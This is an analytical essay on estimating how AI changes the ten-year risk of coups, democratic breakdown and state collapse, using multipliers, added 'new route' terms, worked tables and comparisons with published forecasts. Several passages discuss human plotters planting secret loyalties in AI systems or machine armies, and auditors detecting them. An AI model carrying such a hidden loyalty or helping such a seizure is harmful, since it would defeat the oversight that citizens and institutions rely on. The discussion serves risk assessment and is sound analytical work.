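A forecaster can combine a country's starting risk with the evidence on AI in two ways. If AI strengthens a cause that has brought down governments before, she multiplies the historical rate. If AI opens a route that nobody could have taken before, history supplies no rate to multiply, and she adds a separate term:

P(new route) = P(the route opens) × P(someone tries it, if open) × P(it works, if tried)

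The estimate can change by orders of magnitude depending on whether AI strengthens existing causes of coups or opens a new route to one. Suppose AI raised a fragile state's chance of a successful coup over ten years from 40 to 50 per cent. If it did so by strengthening existing causes, it multiplied the underlying risk by about 1.4, which would raise the chance in a rich, old democracy only from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. If it did so by opening a new route, that route must have had about a 17 per cent chance of success by itself. If the route were equally open in the rich democracy, the chance of a successful coup there would also be about 17 per cent.

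Multiplying a ten-year chance directly can produce nonsense, since three times 40 per cent is 120 per cent. The factor *m* should apply to the underlying risk instead. With *P*₀ as the ten-year chance without AI, the full formula is:

P(with AI) = 1 − (1 − *P*₀)^*m* × (1 − P(new route))

With *m* = 3 and no new route, a 40 per cent chance becomes 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent.

### Which mechanisms multiply and which add

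| Mechanism | Outcome | Method |
|---|---|---|
| False reports to officers during a coup | Coup | Multiply |
| AI that does a leader's surveillance and propaganda work | Executive coup | Multiply |
| AI that helps angry people organise | Mass uprising | Multiply |
| Facial recognition used against protesters | Mass uprising | Multiply by less than one |
| Job losses and falling tax revenue | Uprising, breakdown of democracy, state collapse | Multiply |
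| Floods of AI-written lawsuits | State collapse | Multiply by about one |
| Machines that replace soldiers and obey one person, openly or secretly | Coup or executive coup | Add |
| A company's private army of drones | Seizure by outsiders | Add |
| A lasting attack on many public systems at once | State collapse | Add |

A case in the second row can turn into one in the seventh. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson describes a "phase shift" when AI stops assisting officials and soldiers and starts replacing them. Applying a multiplier to the historical rate makes sense until that point, after which the rate no longer describes the leader's situation.

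The forum post *Pathways to Collapse* separates AI that puts government systems under stress from AI that helps insiders capture the state. This is a sensible way to sort threats, but it does not determine how to combine each one with the historical record. Insiders have captured states many times without AI, so much of the second group should be estimated by multiplying the historical rate by a factor for AI's effect.

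A multiplier should reflect how much of the total risk the mechanism affects. If it changes a cause behind a share *s* of past events by a factor *k*, then:

*m* = 1 + *s* × (*k* − 1)

Leaders already in office caused 76 per cent of the democratic breakdowns in Treisman's Freedom House count. If AI made breakdowns of this kind 60 per cent more likely and did nothing else, total breakdowns would rise by a factor of 1 + 0.76 × 0.6, or about 1.5. For coups in a fragile state, false reports might raise the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, a factor of 1.2. If better surveillance also prevented a fifth of coup attempts, the combined factor would be 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, so the rate of successful coups would barely change.

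### Seizure of power over ten years

For the rich democracy, "seizure" means any breakdown of democracy, whether by a coup or by a leader in office. For the fragile state, a poor African country with a recent coup, it means a successful coup. Only the starting risks are based on historical records. The other inputs are illustrative placeholders for readers' own estimates.

| Input | Rich democracy: low | Middle | High | Fragile state: low | Middle | High |
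|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without AI | 0.4% | 2% | 6% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| New route opens | 2% | 15% | 50% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Someone tries it | 5% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| It works | 10% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| **Risk with AI** | **0.4%** | **3.9%** | **23%** | **21%** | **46%** | **85%** |

In the middle case for the rich democracy, the multiplier raises the risk from 2 to 3 per cent. The new route adds 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.9 per cent. The new route is less likely to open in the fragile state, because a poor government is unlikely to have replaced many soldiers with machines by 2036. However, plotters there would be more willing to try it.

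The high and low cases are more extreme than they look, because each sets all five inputs to one end of their range. That combination would be very unlikely if the inputs were independent. They are partly linked, since very rapid AI progress would push up several of them together, but the high case still requires nearly everything to go wrong.

The United States needs a higher starting risk than other rich democracies, about 10 per cent using the rough adjustment for the weakening of Congress in 2025. With the middle values for everything else, its total risk is about 15 per cent, two-thirds of which is unrelated to AI.

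### State collapse over ten years

The new route to collapse is an attack that disables tax, payroll, telephone and electricity systems together and keeps them down. Hacking tools cross borders, so the table gives both countries the same chance that such an attack becomes possible. The chance that it would then cause collapse is low, because collapse requires six months of disruption and the best-known past attacks kept public systems down for about ten weeks at most.

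| Input | Rich democracy: low | Middle | High | Fragile state: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without AI | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3 |
| New route opens | 2% | 10% | 40% | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Someone tries it | 5% | 10% | 30% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| It works | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| **Risk with AI** | **0.02%** | **0.17%** | **1.8%** | **1.6%** | **7.4%** | **22%** |

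The middle multiplier for collapse in the rich democracy comes from the seizure estimate, in which AI adds 1.9 percentage points to the chance that democracy breaks down. At most about 3 per cent of past regime changes led to collapse, and applying that share to the 1.9 points adds about 0.06 points to the chance of collapse. This raises the chance from 0.1 per cent to about 0.16 per cent, a multiplier of roughly 1.5.

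If a multiplier of 1.5 applied to every country with more than a million people, the expected number of collapses worldwide would rise from 2–4 to 3–6 over the decade. One or two extra collapses would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time in the rich democracy's middle case for seizure, which gives 3.9 per cent.

| Input | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
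|---|---|---|
| Risk without AI | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| New route opens | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Multiplier | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Someone tries it | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| It works | 3.3% | 4.4% |

The starting risk affects the estimate more than any AI input does. Among the AI inputs, the multiplier and the chance that the route opens have about the same effect.

In the fragile state, the multiplier matters much more than the new route. Varying the multiplier across its range moves the risk of a coup from 34 to 64 per cent, while raising the new route's chance of opening from 1 to 20 per cent moves it only from 46 to 48 per cent. The multiplier also has the largest effect on the risk of collapse there, moving it from 4 to 14 per cent. Research on fragile states should therefore concentrate on how AI affects soldiers' expectations, government revenue and armed groups. For rich democracies, research on automated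 armies and control of the best AI is more useful.

The estimates can be misleading for autocracies such as China and Russia. Davidson told AXRP that these countries are at very large risk of an executive coup because their rulers have already completed "the first half or more" of the steps. But AI that made such a ruler impossible to remove would reduce the number of coups and regime changes.

### Published estimates

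| Source | What the forecast covers | Answer | Approximate ten-year equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Future of Life Institute | AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years | 10% | 3.5% |
| Davidson, Future of Life Institute | The same risk from existing political trends, ignoring AI | 2% | 0.7% |
| Davidson, AXRP | AI-enabled coup in the United States, no deadline | 10% | None |
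| Treisman, Good Authority | Breakdown of US democracy in one year, as of 2016 | Under 1 in 3,000 | Under 0.3% |
| Metaculus | Successful coup in the United States before 2040 | 2% | A little over 1% |
| Metaculus | Successful coup in Mali before 2040 | 63% | 52% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least two of eight large democracies turn authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | 25% | 8% per country |

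The last column assumes a constant risk, but Davidson expects the risk to rise as AI becomes capable enough and to fall later if governments deploy systems that obey the law. Most of his 10 per cent risk could therefore come in a single decade. He gave no number when asked about the next five years.

Davidson called his AXRP figure "very made up". He supposed a 40 per cent chance that an executive would do something as drastic as planting a secret loyalty, and a 40 per cent chance that it would work. Multiplying these gives 16 per cent, which he treated as roughly 10. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a company and a head of state offer separate routes. Adding the two routes would give 32 per cent. If they shared one step and were otherwise independent, the total would be 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²), or about 26 per cent.

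He also argued that the second step might fail because no single AI model would control an army's weapons. A plotter would need his model to build loyalty into hundreds of specialised systems that contractors and officers were also checking. In the illustrative estimate, this argument bears on the probability assigned to "it works".

The middle case for the United States, 15 per cent in ten years, is well above Davidson's estimate, mainly because it assumes a higher risk without AI. That risk is 10 per cent in ten years here, whereas Davidson puts it at 2 per cent over 30 years. AI adds about 5 points in this estimate and 8 in his. Treisman's 2018 article for Good Authority described conditions before the recent decline.

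The question *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, covers coups whether or not AI is involved. A coup counts if most of a fixed set of sources report it, and the set includes Reuters, the BBC, and Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. Fifteen countries, from Finland to China, had the same 1 per cent forecast, so small figures on the site probably mean only "very unlikely". The Mali figure comes from a June 2026 Metaculus listing and falls within the 25 to 60 per cent range used here for a fragile state.

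The panel figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public in May and June. The panel estimated how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040 when no assumption was made about AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of four or more and a 5 per cent chance of five or more. If the eight democracies faced equal and independent risks, the 25 per cent figure would mean that each had about a 12 per cent chance of turning authoritarian by 2040, or 8 per cent in ten years.

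If the new route were certain to open, the middle case for a rich democracy would give 9 per cent, which is fairly close to the panel's figure. The closeness is partly luck, because the panel's figure is for a more severe outcome. The panel used the ratings of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), which place "hybrid regimes" between democracies and authoritarian states. A country could stop being a democracy by V-Dem's definition long before the EIU called it authoritarian. The EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes full democracies as "extremely stable", but names the United States as a glaring exception to a year of stabilisation elsewhere.

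The published forecasts most relevant to state collapse are for civil war. Metaculus' *Will there be major civil unrest or rioting in America before 2031?* (2023) was listed in October 2025 with a forecast of 75 per cent, alongside one of 3 per cent for a second American civil war in the same period. In the June 2026 listing, the forecast for civil war in Niger before 2036 was 67 per cent. Most civil wars do not end in state collapse, so the chance of collapse could be much lower than these figures.

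### How far forecasts of advanced AI disagree

The chance that a new route opens depends on when AI becomes capable enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when three groups think AI will have an even chance of achieving an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast is 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 2037 among the public.

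Forecasts for broader abilities vary much more. Respondents to the same survey estimated when AI would outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Davidson, by contrast, told the Future of Life Institute that nobody could rule out automated AI research within three years and superintelligent AI a year later.

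*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging the forecasts of more experts would not remove much of the uncertainty, because each expert is unsure. Most of the forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

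Suppose two forecasters agree that, if sufficiently advanced AI exists in time, there is a 30 per cent chance that armies or companies will use it in a way that opens the route. One thinks such AI has a 10 per cent chance of existing in time, and the other thinks 80 per cent. They therefore put the chance of the route opening at 3 and 24 per cent. With the other middle inputs unchanged, their estimates of seizure in a rich democracy are 3.2 and 4.4 per cent. The gap would widen if the forecaster who expects fast progress also chose a higher multiplier, as she probably should.

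An estimate that assumes rapid AI progress, like Hammond's claim about an intelligence explosion, should be weighted by the probability of such progress before it is compared with an ordinary forecast. An earlier survey by the same panel asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. The answer was 23 per cent, which is not a probability of rapid progress and so cannot supply the weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) drew criticism for presenting it as one, and the institute corrected its wording.

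### Errors that distort the estimate

Forecasters often count one cause twice. Someone might double the risk of revolt because AI destroys jobs, then double it again because AI persuades people to protest. But in Africa, phones increased protest only during downturns, so the second doubling may largely count the effect of job losses again. A forecaster makes the same mistake by raising the American starting risk because Congress is weak, then raising the multiplier because Congress cannot restrain a president who uses AI.

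An estimate can also come out too low if it treats steps that depend on one another as independent. Suppose weak and strong oversight of AI are equally likely, and each of Davidson's two steps has a 70 per cent chance under weak oversight and a 10 per cent chance under strong oversight. Each step is 40 per cent likely on average, and multiplying those averages gives 16 per cent for both. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 25 per cent. The error grows with the number of steps, so a danger can look negligible only because someone divided it into many. To avoid this, the forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened.

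A vivid scenario tends to seem more likely than it is, because each added detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen. A story with ten details, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts and found that democratic backsliding and companies' capture of their regulators were among their main concerns about AI (CFR, 2026). Those concerns are a good reason to study the risks, but they don't show how large the risks are.

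The absence of past cases is weak evidence of safety when the means did not exist. No one has seized a country with a secretly loyal army of machines, but no country has yet had a machine army. The rule that puts the upper limit on a yearly risk at 3 ÷ *N* gives no limit when *N* is zero. Even a long record covers only the conditions of its time. Nord and colleagues call the recent fall in American democracy the most dramatic in the country's history, so decades of stability before 2025 are a weaker guide than they were. However, a lack of cases is not evidence of danger either, and many imagined routes to power have no precedent because they do not work.

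Shocks that hit many countries at once make the average a poor guide to any one decade. In the middle case, each rich democracy has a 0.9 per cent chance of a seizure by the new route. If the 38 OECD countries faced that risk independently, the chance of at least one such seizure would be 29 per cent. If the route instead opened in all of them or in none, that chance would be 14 per cent, but there would be more than two seizures on average when it opened. The expected number of seizures is the same in both calculations.

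Forecasters also make simple mistakes when converting probabilities between time periods. In a comment on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), a forecasting site, one user correctly calculated about an 81 per cent chance of at least one successful coup in a year from a rate of 1.65 a year, but then halved it to 40 per cent for six months. The right figure is 1 − √0.19, or about 56 per cent, because some years have coups in both halves.

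### Observations that should change the estimate

Davidson suggested several things to watch, including the gap between leading AI companies, the automation of armies and governments, and how much legislators and courts can see of what powerful AI is doing. The table links these and other observations to the estimate's inputs.

| Observation | Input | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One officer can direct hundreds of armed machines, and one developer supplies most of them | New route to seizure opens | Up |
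| The best AI pulls a year or more ahead of the best downloadable models | New route to seizure opens | Up |
| Armies adopt machines that refuse unlawful orders, and outsiders confirm it in tests | New route to seizure opens | Down |
| Investigators find a loyalty that someone planted in a deployed AI system | Someone tries it | Up |
| Auditors reliably find hidden loyalties without knowing whether there is one to find | It works (seizure) | Down |
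| A government replaces the staff who approve surveillance or run elections with AI | Multiplier for seizure in democracies | Up |
| Officers in a coup attempt change sides because of an AI-made report | Multiplier for coups | Up |
| A fragile state loses much of its revenue to AI while armed groups grow | Multiplier for state collapse | Up |
| AI agents keep several public services down for weeks against determined defenders | New route to collapse opens | Up |
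| A government pays its soldiers and police for a month with its main computers, telephones and banks out of action | It works (collapse) | Down |
| A country's economy or politics worsens abruptly | Risk without AI | Up |

The last row reflects student research described in LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?* The research covers 150 countries over four decades and finds that rapid changes predict coups more reliably than long-run conditions do, although they don't predict exactly when coups will happen.

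For the United States, forecasters can also follow the Metaculus Democracy Threat Index. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, chose 39 events or conditions in areas such as elections and the rule of law, and Metaculus asks whether each will occur in a given two-year period. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, the expected level for 2027–28 peaked at 47 per cent in late 2025 and then fell to 39. Many of the events are much less serious than the end of democracy, so this figure is not the probability that democracy will end. Comparisons with earlier years are weak because the group chose its questions in 2025 with that year's worries in mind. A change in the forecast for the same period is more informative, and forecasters should use it to adjust the starting risk rather than the terms for AI.

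The estimate will need different inputs for different countries. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, a pilot index, gives Denmark 86.2 points and China 28.6, and its ten highest scorers are all liberal democracies. Such scores can help rank countries, but there are too few known cases of AI-assisted backsliding to convert them into probabilities.

Most single observations should change the overall estimate only a little. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that Anthropic's Mythos model makes some coups more plausible, because fewer people could now cause targeted disruption. If that doubled the chance of an attempt succeeding from 30 to 60 per cent, the middle estimate for a rich democracy would rise from 3.9 to 4.7 per cent. A forecaster who moved from 4 to 20 per cent on the same news would have to explain which other inputs had changed.
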